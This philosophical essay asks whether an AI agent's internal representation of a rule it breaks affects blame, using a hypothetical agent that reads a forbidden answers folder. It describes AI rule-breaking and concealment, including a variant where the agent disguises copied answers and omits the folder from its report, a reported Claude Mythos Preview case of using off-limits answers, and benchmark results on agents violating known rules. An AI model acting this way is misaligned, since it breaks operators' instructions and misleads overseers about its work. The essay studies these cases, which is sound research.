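# Does an AI system's represented knowledge of a rule bear on blaming it for breaking the rule?

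## What is being asked when an AI system breaks a rule it has represented

Blame usually depends in part on what the wrongdoer knew. Someone who breaks a rule without having heard of it can often plead ignorance. We have to infer what a person knew from their words and conduct, but researchers can also examine an AI system's internal activity while it acts. Sometimes they find a pattern that marks an action as forbidden even as the system carries it out. For example, the AI company Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions and "is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". It is not obvious what such a pattern adds to a judgment of blame, especially when it may not have influenced what the system did.

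In a hypothetical case, an operator gives forty estimation problems to an AI agent, a language model connected to software tools that let it open files and run commands. The directory it works in also holds a folder of answers, which a colleague left there for grading. The operator's instructions prohibit only one thing, which is reading that folder. Partway through the job, the agent reads it and submits figures based on what it found.

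The reading is the same in each of the following versions. The difference lies in what was going on inside the system.

- Nothing in the system's internal activity marks opening the folder as off limits. Perhaps the session ran so long that the surrounding software had dropped the opening instructions.
- A pattern marks the act as forbidden and makes the agent less likely to go ahead, but the pressure to finish the problems is stronger. This is *outweighed awareness*.
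- The same pattern is present and makes no difference. Take it away, and the agent opens the folder at the same moment and for the same reasons. This is *idle awareness*.
- The pattern helps the agent get away with it. Because the system registers the reading as off limits, it roughens the copied figures until they look like estimates and leaves the folder out of its report. This is *exploited awareness*.

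*Represented awareness* is a representation, present while the system acts, that marks the action as breaking a norm. The term covers the outweighed, idle and exploited cases. A norm is any rule, instruction or moral standard that permits, requires or forbids an action. "Awareness" here does not imply consciousness.

The exploited version has a close counterpart in practice. According to Transformer's April 2026 news article *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, came across the answer to a numerical task in a database that was off limits to it, and then gave a confidence interval that was "tight but not implausibly tight". A real run may not fit just one version. A pattern might have no effect when the agent opens the folder, but affect how the agent conceals this a minute later. The pattern would then be idle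 in the reading and exploited in the hiding, and the verdicts on the two could differ because they are separate acts.

### What it takes to find a rule inside a model

A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers that training has tuned on text. Given some text, it computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. When the model works as an agent, some of the text it produces consists of commands, which the software runs before adding the results to the text. All the model does to "open the folder" is give a high enough probability to the text of a command.

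Between the incoming text and those probabilities lie the model's activations, the numbers it computes along the way. The tuned numbers stay fixed after training, whereas the activations change with every input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describe how they build up in the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Each token starts as a long list of numbers, h₀. Every layer of the network then reads the running total and adds to it, so that after three layers the total is

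h₃ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + (a₃ + m₃)

Here a₁ is what the first layer brings in from other parts of the text, m₁ is what it then computes at a single position, and so on up the layers. Because layers add to a shared total, something an early layer wrote can remain there after every later layer has stopped using it, which matters for the answers folder.

A representation is a pattern in an AI system's internal activity that carries information about something, such as whether an action is forbidden. Researchers often look for it as a direction, a fixed list of numbers φ whose product with the activity h, written φ·h, is large when the information is present and small when it is absent. Barez and colleagues regard the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

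Information is *decodable* when an outside tool can recover it from the activations, whether or not the model uses it. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier trained separately from the model. For the answers folder, researchers would collect activations from many moments when an agent was about to do something its instructions forbade, and from many when the same sort of action was allowed. They would label each example and fit ŷ = g(W·h + b), where h is the activations, W and b are the numbers to fit, and g turns the resulting score into a predicted label, ŷ. If the probe sorts new cases correctly, the prohibition is decodable. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives a simpler example, in which a probe on the first hidden layer of a translation model could reveal whether the input was in English or French.

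An accurate probe does not show that the model used the information. Similarly, a thermometer on the wall shows a room's temperature even if the heater runs on a timer and never uses the reading. Barez and colleagues give several reasons why an accurate probe can mislead. Later layers may never use the information. The probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the property it is meant to detect; in the invented case, it could be responding to the word "answers" in a file path and not to the prohibition. A sufficiently flexible probe can also find patterns in noise, so careful researchers train another on randomly assigned labels and check how much worse it does.

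The same caution applies to tools that translate activations into English sentences. Anthropic warns that its own tool can hallucinate. It also warns that the tool's descriptions, on their own, show only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it reasons about the concept or acts on it.

### Senses of "knowing the rule"

In the least demanding sense, representing a rule means having it in memory. The operator's prohibition is in the text the model is processing, and the agent could repeat it on request. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) tested this by asking models to restate their constraints at the end of a long exchange. The restatements were 97.3% accurate overall, and they stayed accurate in runs whose output broke the constraints. The study calls this pattern "knows-but-violates", though "can recite but violates" would be closer to what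 the test measured.

To mark *this act* as a violation, the system must also connect the rule, or the facts that make the act harmful, with what it is doing now. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 office tasks in which the only difficulty is making that connection. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. One page gives the temperature of the hot tub as 40 °C, and another records that the client is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Agents opened the decisive page in at least 99.3% of runs, and when asked about the same pages, they flagged the harm. Yet general-purpose open-weight and flagship models took the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and its settings. The range fell to 1.1% to 22.0% when the user's instruction stated the hazard in a sentence. Proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI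 stayed at or below 3.6%, some of them partly because they also left harmless work undone. So a system can have all the relevant facts, and draw the right conclusion when asked, yet still take the harmful action during a task. Behaviour alone does not show whether the agents that booked the session without comment failed to mark the act as harmful or marked it and went ahead.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and some agents acknowledged the conflict there. Zhou and colleagues found that in 81% to 87% of one DeepSeek model's harmful runs, the reasoning stated the conflict before the agent confirmed. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found something similar with explicit rules in *Unfinished-Bench*. They gave 12 models workplace tasks that no agent could complete without breaking a rule in an internal document, and told the agents to keep going until the job was done.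 The agents broke the rule in 43.6% of runs, and 98.3% of those violations came after the agent had encountered the rule. In 87 of 98 violations that a separate model reviewed, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it.

That last figure shows less than it may seem to, because an agent can write down a rule without writing that its act would break it. For example, it can note that a payment needs two signatures and then reason that an emergency procedure applies when the procedure's conditions are not met. In the reviewed runs, agents most often broke rules through mistaken exceptions like this. An agent's activations may also mark an act as forbidden when its visible reasoning doesn't mention this. And a rule in memory doesn't always influence an agent to the same degree. When the user stated the same rules directly, the violation rate fell to 8.5%.

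Whether the system is conscious of the rule is a separate question. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess consciousness in AI, distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience, from access consciousness, in which information is available to the whole system for reasoning, verbal report and guiding action. A probe that finds the prohibition shows that the information is available to an outside tool. This doesn't establish phenomenal consciousness, or access consciousness, which requires that the information be available to the system itself. Experiments on whether models can report their own internal states come closer, but *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) claims only that such results are arguably evidence for a form of access consciousness, and says that they don't bear directly on phenomenal consciousness.

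### Cause, liability and blame

Suppose the agent's reading of the folder ruins an evaluation that took a company a month to prepare. In all four versions, the agent caused the loss, in the sense that its conduct contributed to it, but this does not settle who, if anyone, is to blame. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), a paper on the philosophy of criminal law, gives the example of a guest who knocks over a Ming vase. The guest is a cause of the breakage but is not to blame for it if a running child shoved the guest into the vase, or if the vase had been standing for a few minutes behind a door that the guest had no reason to open carefully.

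Legal liability, meaning exposure to a penalty or an order to pay, can exist without blame, and blame can exist without liability. English law has made it an offence to be found drunk in a highway, and a person can be guilty of it even if police officers carried them there. The paper condemns such liability without fault as unjust. A guest who carelessly breaks the vase, on the other hand, deserves some blame but has not committed criminal damage, which requires intention or recklessness. A court might also order someone to pay for the ruined evaluation without considering what the agent's activations contained.

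Blameworthiness means being an appropriate target of blame for an act. Philosophers usually think it depends on two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes as individually necessary and jointly sufficient. The *control condition* requires that the agent had enough control over the act. The *epistemic condition* requires that the agent knew, believed or was aware of certain things about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* notes that some philosophers treat the epistemic condition as part of the control condition, reasoning that a person who does not know what they are doing is not properly in control of it.

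### The questions that follow

The idle version of the case raises the question of whether a fact that caused nothing can affect responsibility. It differs from the version with no representation only by a pattern that had no effect, since the same causes lead the system to read the same folder in both. Anyone who thinks that blame should follow the actual causes of an act therefore has reason to judge the two alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* traces much recent work on actual causes to a 1969 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. But the epistemic condition, as it stands, requires only that the agent be aware, not that the awareness affect what the agent does. And a person who knew perfectly well and gave the matter no weight can seem worse than one who had no idea.

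One question is whether a model's representation of a rule counts as the kind of knowledge that matters for blame. Strict knowledge may not be required, since recent writers on the epistemic condition for moral responsibility mostly ask for true belief, though they disagree about whether the belief must be conscious. The belief may also need to be about particular things, such as what one is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives to it. A pattern that marks the folder as forbidden covers at most part of that list, because a model could register that an instruction rules out an action without believing that the action would be wrong. A more basic doubt is whether an AI system is the sort of thing that anyone can blame, given that very young children also cause harm and most people do not hold them morally responsible for it.

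In principle, researchers can test whether the representation affected the agent's behaviour by erasing the pattern from the activations, letting the agent carry on, and seeing whether it still opens the folder. A change in behaviour is evidence that the pattern mattered, provided that the erasure did not damage something else. The absence of a change is harder to interpret. As Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold the same information in more than one place or reach the same behaviour by another path, so removing one copy and seeing no difference does not show that the agent's awareness had no effect.

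## Can something that did not influence a decision affect responsibility for it?

The case for answering no grew out of an attack on the principle, which most philosophers had taken for granted, that a person is morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, imagined two men, Black and Jones. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and is ready to force him, but would rather keep his own involvement hidden, so he waits to see what Jones decides. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will make him do it with a threat, a potion or direct tampering with his brain. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes.

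Jones could not have done otherwise, but this hardly seems to excuse him. Black's readiness to intervene removed Jones's alternatives without explaining why he acted, and Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons if Black had been absent. Frankfurt concluded that when a fact is irrelevant in this way, it is "quite gratuitous to assign it any weight" in judging responsibility.

Not everyone thinks the story refutes the principle. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, a set of course notes, describes a common objection. Black needs some early sign that Jones is about to decide the other way, and whether Jones gives that sign is still open, so Jones keeps a thin alternative. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues that people who already believe the principle should not give it up because of such stories. But the case for "no"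 doesn't depend on refuting the principle. It requires only that Black's unused plan makes no difference to how much we should blame Jones, and someone who thinks Jones had a thin alternative can accept that.

Black's presence would have been an excuse if it had counted, whereas idle awareness would make things worse for the agent. A closer parallel would be a case in which something incriminating doesn't affect responsibility for an act because it had no influence on the act. Frankfurt describes such a case. Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do something. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that, and he is so frightened that he forgets his decision and acts from fear alone. Jones may be fully responsible for having made the decision, and it may reflect badly on his character, but he is not responsible for the act, because the decision played no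 part in producing it. The parallel is imperfect because Jones had forgotten his decision by the time he acted, whereas idle awareness is present during the act.

In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built a theory of responsibility around the process that actually leads to an act. They asked whether that process responds to reasons, which depends on what it would have done if the reasons had been different. Sartorio (2018), in *Précis of Causation and free will*, a summary of her book, thinks such theories should stay focused on actual causes. On her view, how freely someone acts depends only on the actual causes of the act and on whatever makes them the causes, so two agents cannot differ in freedom unless the causes of their acts differ.

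Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. A fact that plays no part in explaining an act cannot reduce the agent's responsibility for it. (Black's unused plan does not excuse Jones.)
2. Such a fact cannot increase the agent's responsibility either. (The forgotten decision does not incriminate the frightened Jones.)
3. So if two acts have the same actual causes, the agents are equally responsible for them.
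4. Idle awareness is not among the causes of the act.
5. So an agent with idle awareness is exactly as responsible for the act as it would have been with no awareness at all.

If this is right, we should not judge the agent's reading of the answers folder differently because researchers find that it represented a prohibition that had no effect on its decision.

The steps go beyond what the two philosophers claim. Frankfurt asks why a fact should count when it helps us understand neither what made a person act nor what the person might have done in other circumstances. Black's plan helps with neither. Idle awareness doesn't help explain the act, but it does help with the second question, because an agent that registers a prohibition and goes ahead shows us what it does when it registers one, while an agent that never registered it doesn't. Sartorio's claim is about the freedom that responsibility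 requires. Someone could agree that the aware and the unaware agent acted equally freely and still blame them differently, if blame also depends on what they knew.

### Two cases in which idle knowledge seems to count

Suppose a contractor starts a pile driver at six in the morning because the tide is right. She knows the noise will wake the patients in the hospice next door, but that knowledge gives her no motive to start or to wait. Another contractor starts an identical machine for the same reason, next to a hospice that she has never heard of and could not have been expected to know about.

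Step 3 seems to imply that the two contractors are equally responsible for waking the patients. But the one who knew is surely to blame, and the other has a good excuse. The case has the same structure as an experiment on side effects by the philosopher Joshua Knobe. Criminal law also often treats this kind of foresight as knowledge, even when the offender did not aim at the result.

A driver parks across an ambulance bay to buy a coffee. It crosses his mind that this is wrong, but the thought doesn't affect his decision. He isn't torn, and he gets no thrill from breaking the rule. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyone in the debate over the epistemic condition agrees that people are blameworthy when they consciously act against their own moral judgment, and this may even be the paradigm of blameworthiness. In many such cases, the judgment gives the person some motivation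 not to act, but not enough to stop them. The driver's judgment gave him none, but it would be strange for him to say in his defence that he knew it was wrong and it didn't bother him.

One objection applies to the contractor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* report that Michael Zimmerman denies that consequences, even foreseen ones, add to the blame an agent incurs by deciding to do wrong. If he is right, the woken patients do not add to her blame. But foreseeing them could still make her decision a decision to do wrong, so the objection changes what we blame her for without making her and the other contractor equally blameworthy. It doesn't affect the driver, since his fault lies in the decision.

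### How knowledge could count without moving the agent

A supporter of the actual-causes view can deny that the two contractors' acts have the same causes. Sartorio argues that free acts have many causes that we tend to miss because they are absences. Suppose an addict and a non-addict each take a drug out of a strong desire for it. The non-addict is also responding to the absence of an emergency, since an emergency would have changed the decision. The addict is much less sensitive to that absence, so the two differ in control despite acting on the same desire. The theory therefore needs absences to be possible causes. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Causation and Free Will* lists this as one of four features of causation that the theory relies on.

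In the same way, we might say that the contractor who knew started the machine partly because she did not care about the patients. If she had cared, she would have waited. The other contractor might be just as callous, but caring would not have stopped her, because she did not know that there was anyone to care about. Her position is like that of a witness in an example of Sartorio's that Clarke (2018) discusses in *Free will, causation, and absence*. The witness sees a robbery and decides not to phone the police. Unknown to the witness, an accomplice would have cut the line at the first attempt. Both philosophers think that the failure to try is not why no call reached the police. Similarly, the ignorant contractor's callousness is not why the patients woke. The knowing contractor's callousness is why they woke in her case, because she knew about them and so caring would have stopped her,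 even though the knowledge itself did not influence her decision.

If this works, it undermines the argument at step 5, because idle awareness could affect which absences cause the act without itself being a cause. But it would also make a great many absences causes. Clarke points out that the causes of a man's act would include the absence of a space alien poised to destroy him if anyone planned to interfere. In a neural network, whenever a piece of information would have stopped the act if a later layer had used it, the failure to use it would be a cause. We would need some way to tell the failures that reflect on the agent from those that are just missing connections.

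The reply may also undercut the cases that made the view attractive. On the usual test, the absence of a reason causes an act only if the reason, had it been present, would have prevented the act. With someone like Black in the background, the reason would not have prevented the act, because he would have made sure of it anyway. The absences then seem not to be causes in exactly the cases where the theory needs them to be. Clarke considers the question unresolved, and *Causation and the Grounds of Freedom* (2018) raises a similar doubt, adding that these cases are the only reason offered for the view. Sartorio allows that if absences can't be causes, some other relation might take the place of causation, but that relation would also have to give the right answers in these cases.

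Clarke's deeper objection is that looking only at the causes of an action omits a central part of the person's freedom. Someone who knowingly acts against a good reason has the capacity to respond to it, even though the reason did not cause what they did. A defender can answer that a real capacity makes a difference to the actual causes. Suppose I step on your foot. If I would have done so even if you had shouted and waved a flashing sign, I had no such capacity. If the shout would have stopped me, its absence is part of why I stepped. On this view, the verdict on the folder agent would depend partly on whether something else, such as a direct warning from the operator, would have stopped it on that occasion.

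Another reply accepts that the contractors' acts have the same causes but holds that knowledge matters because it helps determine what each of them did. Both started a machine, but only one knowingly woke a ward full of patients. Montminy (2021), in *Defending the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, describes a grandfather who freely gives Betty what he knows is peanut butter, having had no way of finding out that she is allergic to it. He is blameless because he does not know that giving it to her is wrong. To act freely, then, people need to know what they are doing, but to be blameworthy they must also know, or be in a position to know, that it is wrong. This second requirement can be met even if the knowledge does not help produce the act.

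A similar reply is that knowledge changes what an act expresses. Someone who goes ahead while fully aware of the patients can show a disregard for them that someone ignorant of them cannot. Quality-of-will theories start from this idea.

On this reply, blame depends on more than causes. We then need to explain why the contractor's knowledge counts when Black's plan does not, since neither influenced what was done. The natural answer is that her knowledge is part of how she sees her situation, whereas Jones doesn't know that Black exists. I think most people would accept that for a person with the thought in mind. The reply also leaves the actual-causes view intact as an account of freedom, so it seems to concede less than the other replies. It is harder to apply to an AI system, because if no later computation uses a pattern, someone has to show that the pattern is part of the system's view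 of the situation and not just a record left inside it.

One could also accept step 5 and explain away the two cases. On this account, the contractor's knowledge is evidence of what kind of person she is, but doesn't make her any more responsible for the noise. Frankfurt allowed that the frightened Jones's forgotten decision could bear on his character. But evidence stops mattering once we have better evidence. Suppose we have worked with both contractors for years and know that they are equally callous. We would learn nothing new about their characters by finding out which of them knew about her hospice, but it would still seem to settle which of them to blame for waking the patients.

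Even so, a developer may care mostly about the evidence, because an agent that registered a prohibition and ignored it needs a different fix from one that never registered it, whatever we decide about blame.

### Acting from ignorance and acting in ignorance

Like idle knowledge, a mistake can seem to make no difference to what someone does. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguished between acting *from* ignorance, where the ignorance explains the act, and acting *in* ignorance, where the person is ignorant but something else, such as drunkenness or rage, explains the act. He also held that someone who acts from ignorance and does not regret it afterwards acted neither willingly nor against their will.

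Hartman (2021), in *Concomitant ignorance excuses from moral responsibility*, discusses a hard case for this distinction, adapted from Thomas Aquinas. Bill, who plans to murder Vic, is hunting for his dinner in an area restricted to hunting. He shoots what he has very good reason to think is a deer, but it is Vic in a new deerskin coat. Bill is delighted, and would have fired even if he had known it was Vic. Aquinas and, more recently, Kevin Timpe hold that such ignorance does not excuse, because it made no difference to what Bill did.

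Hartman replies that, on both of the main approaches to responsibility, Bill is not to blame for killing Vic. If responsibility rests on control, people are responsible only for consequences whose moral significance they could reasonably have foreseen, and Bill could not have foreseen that he would kill a person. If it rests on character, the relevant part of a person's character has to influence the act, and Bill's did not, because he was trying to get food for dinner.

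The influence also has to be of the right sort. Suppose Bill was hunting to practise for the murder. His malice then helped to cause the shot, but only in the way that a father's worry about his son can give him a headache and lead him to take an aspirin. Taking the aspirin doesn't express his love for his son. It also isn't enough for the outcome to match what the person wanted. A man who is planning to destroy a town with a tornado machine isn't to blame if a natural tornado destroys the town first. Hartman suggests that people who want to blame Bill for the killing are responding to other things for which he may well be blameworthy, such as his malice and his pleasure at Vic's death.

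I find this persuasive, and the story of Jones and Black supports it. Bill shot because he believed he was aiming at a deer, so in Aristotle's terms he acted from ignorance. His malice would have led him to fire even without that belief, but it played no part in the shooting, just as Black played no part in what Jones did.

The contractors provide a cleaner test because their motive is the same with or without the knowledge. Assume that the contractor who had never heard of the hospice would have gone ahead even if she had known about it, because of the tide. Her ignorance then does not seem to explain what she did. Step 5 therefore implies that she and the contractor who knew are equally responsible for waking the patients, so either both have an excuse or neither does. But it is hard to believe that the contractor who knew has an excuse, and hard to blame the other for something she could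 not have foreseen. The better conclusion is that their responsibility differs because of what they knew.

### Why "would have done it anyway" proves less than it seems to

Bill's case shows that a belief can influence someone who would have acted the same way without it. More generally, something can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway. For example, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, while Billy stands by with another rock that he would have thrown if she had not. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, even though Billy would otherwise have broken it.

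Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use a definition of cause that handles this example. Let ST, BT and BS be 1 if Suzy throws, Billy throws and the bottle shatters, and 0 if not. Billy throws exactly when Suzy doesn't, and either rock is enough:

BT = 1 − ST

BS = 1 if ST = 1 or BT = 1

If we change only Suzy's throw, setting ST to 0, then BT becomes 1 and the bottle still shatters. The definition lets us also hold BT at its actual value of 0. The bottle then survives, so Suzy's throw counts as a cause.

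This is why erasing the pattern without changing the folder agent's behavior would not prove that the pattern had no influence. The pattern may have led the agent to the folder, since a guarded folder probably holds something useful, and the file name would have led it there if the pattern had been absent. Erasing the pattern is like removing Suzy while leaving Billy free to throw. To rule this out, the researchers would also have to hold the file name's influence where it was in the original run, so that it could not replace the pattern's.

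The same difficulty arises with people. In another of Frankfurt's examples, Jones has already decided to do something when he is threatened to make him do it, and the threat would have been enough on its own. Frankfurt concedes that it would be very hard to know whether Jones acted because of his decision, the threat or both.

### Putting numbers on the answers folder

Some formal definitions of blame in computer science require the agent to have knowledge, but don't require that knowledge to have influenced the choice. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) defines an agent as blamable for an outcome if the outcome happened and the agent knew how to prevent it. Suppose a truck's brakes fail as it nears a crossing. A driver on the other road could avoid it, but can't tell whether to speed up or slow down. If she chooses wrongly, she is not blamable for the crash. A self-driving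 car that has received the truck's exact speed by radio is blamable if it makes the same choice, whether or not its software ever used the figure.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a *degree* of blameworthiness between 0 and 1. Let a be the act, φ the bad outcome and a′ something else that the agent could have done. The first ingredient is how much more likely the act made the outcome:

δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

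The second is cost. We do not usually blame Bob for Tom's death if Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Writing c(a) for the expected cost of an act, the degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ is

db(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] ÷ N

Here N is a number larger than the cost of any available act. The larger N is, the less an alternative's high cost reduces the blame. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value of db across all the alternatives.

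In the answers folder example, suppose the agent could read the folder at a cost of 1, work out the estimates at a cost of 5, or stop and ask the operator at a cost of 9, and that N is 20. All the numbers in this example are invented. The bad outcome is a worthless evaluation. Its probability is 0.9 if the agent reads the folder and 0.1 if it works out the estimates, since evaluations can fail for other reasons. If the agent asks, the probability is 0.05, because the operator might spot some of those other problems.

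- Compared with estimating: (0.9 − 0.1) × (20 − 4) ÷ 20 = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64
- Compared with asking: (0.9 − 0.05) × (20 − 8) ÷ 20 = 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51

The degree of blameworthiness is therefore 0.64. Asking would have protected the evaluation slightly better, but it is so much more burdensome that the score is based on estimating instead. The calculation doesn't include the prohibition, so the score is 0.64 in all four versions of the case unless registering the prohibition changes the probability of a worthless evaluation.

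The prohibition matters once we score a different outcome, "the agent breaks a rule". Suppose an agent with the pattern assigns a 0.95 probability that reading the folder breaks a rule, and an agent without it assigns 0.05. Neither estimating nor asking breaks any rule.

- With the pattern: 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76
- Without it: 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04

Asking gives the lower figure both times, 0.57 and 0.03. So awareness changes the score enormously, but by the same amount whether other considerations outweighed it, it played no part in the decision, or the agent exploited it. We measure the act against probabilities taken from the agent's beliefs, and the formula has no term for whether the agent consulted those beliefs.

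Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow whichever probabilities we consider most appropriate, including those that the agent should have had. They do not want to excuse a drunk driver who sincerely thought an accident unlikely, or a doctor who was too lazy to read the warnings about a drug. If the operator's instruction was in plain view and the agent failed to register it, we could still use 0.95, and the score would be 0.76 even with no pattern. If the surrounding software had dropped the instruction, 0.05 would be fairer.

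Their account of moral responsibility involves causation and intention as well as the degree of blameworthiness. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its act not affected that outcome. The folder agent would have read the answers whether or not doing so broke a rule. Breaking the rule was therefore a foreseen side effect, like the noise at the hospice. It still counts in full toward the score, which does not depend on intention.

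Their framework can easily represent an unmoved agent, which gives a high probability to "this breaks a rule" and attaches no value to avoiding that. But this blurs the difference between an agent that considers the rule and gives it no weight, like the driver at the ambulance bay, and an agent in which the pattern never reaches the decision because no later layer uses it. It is much less obvious that the second agent deserves the same score.

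Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, objects to a different feature of the definition. Two assassins fire at the same victim, each certain that the other will fire. Each expects the victim to die anyway, so from his point of view firing does not make the death more likely. δ is therefore 0 for both, and neither is responsible under the definition. Beckers finds this unacceptable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a similar result about Jones and Black, in which Jones's degree of blameworthiness for the death is 0 if Black was certain to succeed, even though Jones caused and intended it.

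Beckers's alternative makes an agent responsible for an outcome if the act actually caused it and the agent had an alternative that met one of two tests by the agent's own probabilities:

- the alternative would have made the outcome less likely; or
- it would have left the outcome equally likely, but made it less likely that the agent's own act would cause it.

Roughly, an act is a cause of an outcome if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that together guarantee the outcome, and some other act would not have brought about the outcome by the same route. If the influence is indirect, we trace it one step at a time. On this account, both assassins are responsible. Neither could have made the death less likely by holding fire, but each could have avoided being a cause of it.

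The likelihood of the outcome has to take priority over the likelihood of being a cause of it, as another of Beckers's examples shows. An assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that an accomplice will turn on a switch that sets off a bomb. He can make the explosion certain by turning on a second switch. Because of the wiring, if he turns his switch on, he will be a cause of the explosion only if the accomplice does nothing, which has a 40% chance. If he leaves it off, he will count as a cause if the accomplice acts, which has a 60% chance. Turning it on therefore makes him *less* likely to be a cause of the explosion. It would be absurd to excuse him for that reason, when he has raised the chance of an explosion from 60% to 100%.

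Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which compares the act with an alternative. Among the alternatives that make the outcome least likely, it uses one that makes the agent least likely to cause it. The degree is the probability of the outcome under the act minus its probability under the alternative, plus α times the same difference in the probability that the agent causes the outcome, where α is a weight. If the second difference is negative, it counts as zero.

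Suppose a second agent is working in the same directory, and the first is certain that the second will read the folder and make the evaluation worthless. The first agent reads the folder too, thinking there is a 0.8 chance that its own reading will be a cause of the damage and no chance that estimating instead would be. On the earlier definition, its degree of blameworthiness for the worthless evaluation is 0. If its reading was in fact a cause and α is set at 0.5, its degree of responsibility on Beckers's definition is 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

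As defined, the score does not depend on whether the agent's beliefs affected its choice. Beckers requires a causal link from the act to the outcome, but not from the belief to the act, and assumes that an AI system controls its action whenever its program is running correctly. The score then depends on which probabilities we attribute to the system. Suppose that a probe recovers "forbidden" from the folder agent's activations with 95% confidence. If we take that to be the agent's own estimate, awareness that had no effect on the choice counts as much as awareness that did. If we count only information that could have guided the choice, a pattern that could not affect the decision adds nothing to the score.

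## What theories of blame say about knowing a rule and not acting on it

Philosophers have argued about whether information must be able to guide a choice before it counts against whoever makes the choice, using examples of forgetful doctors, slaveholders and ruthless businessmen. We can also apply their theories to the answers folder if we suppose for now that an AI system can be blamed at all. The conclusions depend on what counts as being aware of a wrong.

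### Kinds of awareness

A belief is *active* while a person is consciously thinking it, and merely *stored* when it would come to mind with the right prompt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji, in which Tara believes that getting drunk is wrong but doesn't think of this as she drinks her third gin and tonic. If only active beliefs count toward blame, Tara has the same excuse as someone who sees nothing wrong with getting drunk, and people could protect themselves from blame by not thinking about what they are doing. In defense of counting only active beliefs, the philosopher Neil Levy has argued that we can reasonably expect people to do only what they could arrive at by explicit reasoning, and nobody can reason explicitly from something they are unaware of.

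The folder agent's pattern doesn't fit very well as either a stored belief or an active one. It is present during the act, so it isn't just stored, but a pattern can be present in the activations without the agent thinking about it. The pattern looks more like an active belief if the prohibition appears in the agent's written reasoning, but if only a probe can find it, it could be stored, active or neither.

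A person can also be aware of an act's *wrong-making feature* without being aware of its *wrongness*. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John presses a button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. John may know that the button will throw her off, which is what makes pressing it wrong, but not believe that it is wrong, perhaps because he grew up among people who thought men were entitled to hurt women. Someone can also believe that an act is wrong in one respect but justified overall.

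The folder agent's pattern picks out one wrong-making feature, the operator's prohibition. It doesn't register that reading the folder will ruin the evaluation.

### Tracing blame back to a clear-eyed wrong

Volitionists, mainly Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Levy in *Hard Luck* (2011), set the strictest condition for blame. They hold that all blame leads back to an act that someone performed while consciously believing it was wrong, all things considered. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgment *akrasia*, and volitionists require the clear-eyed kind, in which the person still has that judgment in mind as they act. *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (FitzPatrick, 2008) sets out Rosen's argument at length. In outline, the argument goes like this.

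1. A person is to blame for a wrong act either directly, or because they are directly to blame for something earlier that led to it.
2. To be directly to blame, the person must know that the reasons on balance count against the act. Ignorance rules this out, whether it is ignorance of the facts or of morality.
3. So anyone directly to blame for an act did it in clear-eyed akrasia.
4. Someone who acts from ignorance can still be to blame, but only if the ignorance is their own fault.
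5. It is their own fault only if they are to blame for whatever led to it, such as failing to check something.
6. The same reasoning applies to that failure. Either it was akratic, or it came from some earlier ignorance, which must also have been the person's fault, and so on.
7. So every blameworthy act either is an act of clear-eyed akrasia or results from one.

Step 5 relies on the idea that we can't choose our beliefs at will, so we can be blamed for ignorance only because of something we did. Suppose a doctor orders a transfusion of the wrong blood type because it doesn't occur to her to check the chart. If she has never had such a lapse before, she did nothing she knew was wrong, and Rosen would not blame her for the harm. But suppose she knows that she forgets to check charts, and has put off asking a colleague to check her orders because it would be embarrassing. The regress then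 ends in that delay, which she knew was wrong.

Rosen added that we can never be confident that an act was akratic, or against the person's own judgment, because the person may have quietly revised that judgment. He therefore thought we should suspend judgment about blame, though he allowed that God or a superpsychologist might be able to identify akratic acts. Finding "forbidden" in a model's activations with a probe isn't enough to identify them, because a system can register a prohibition without judging that it ought to obey it on this occasion.

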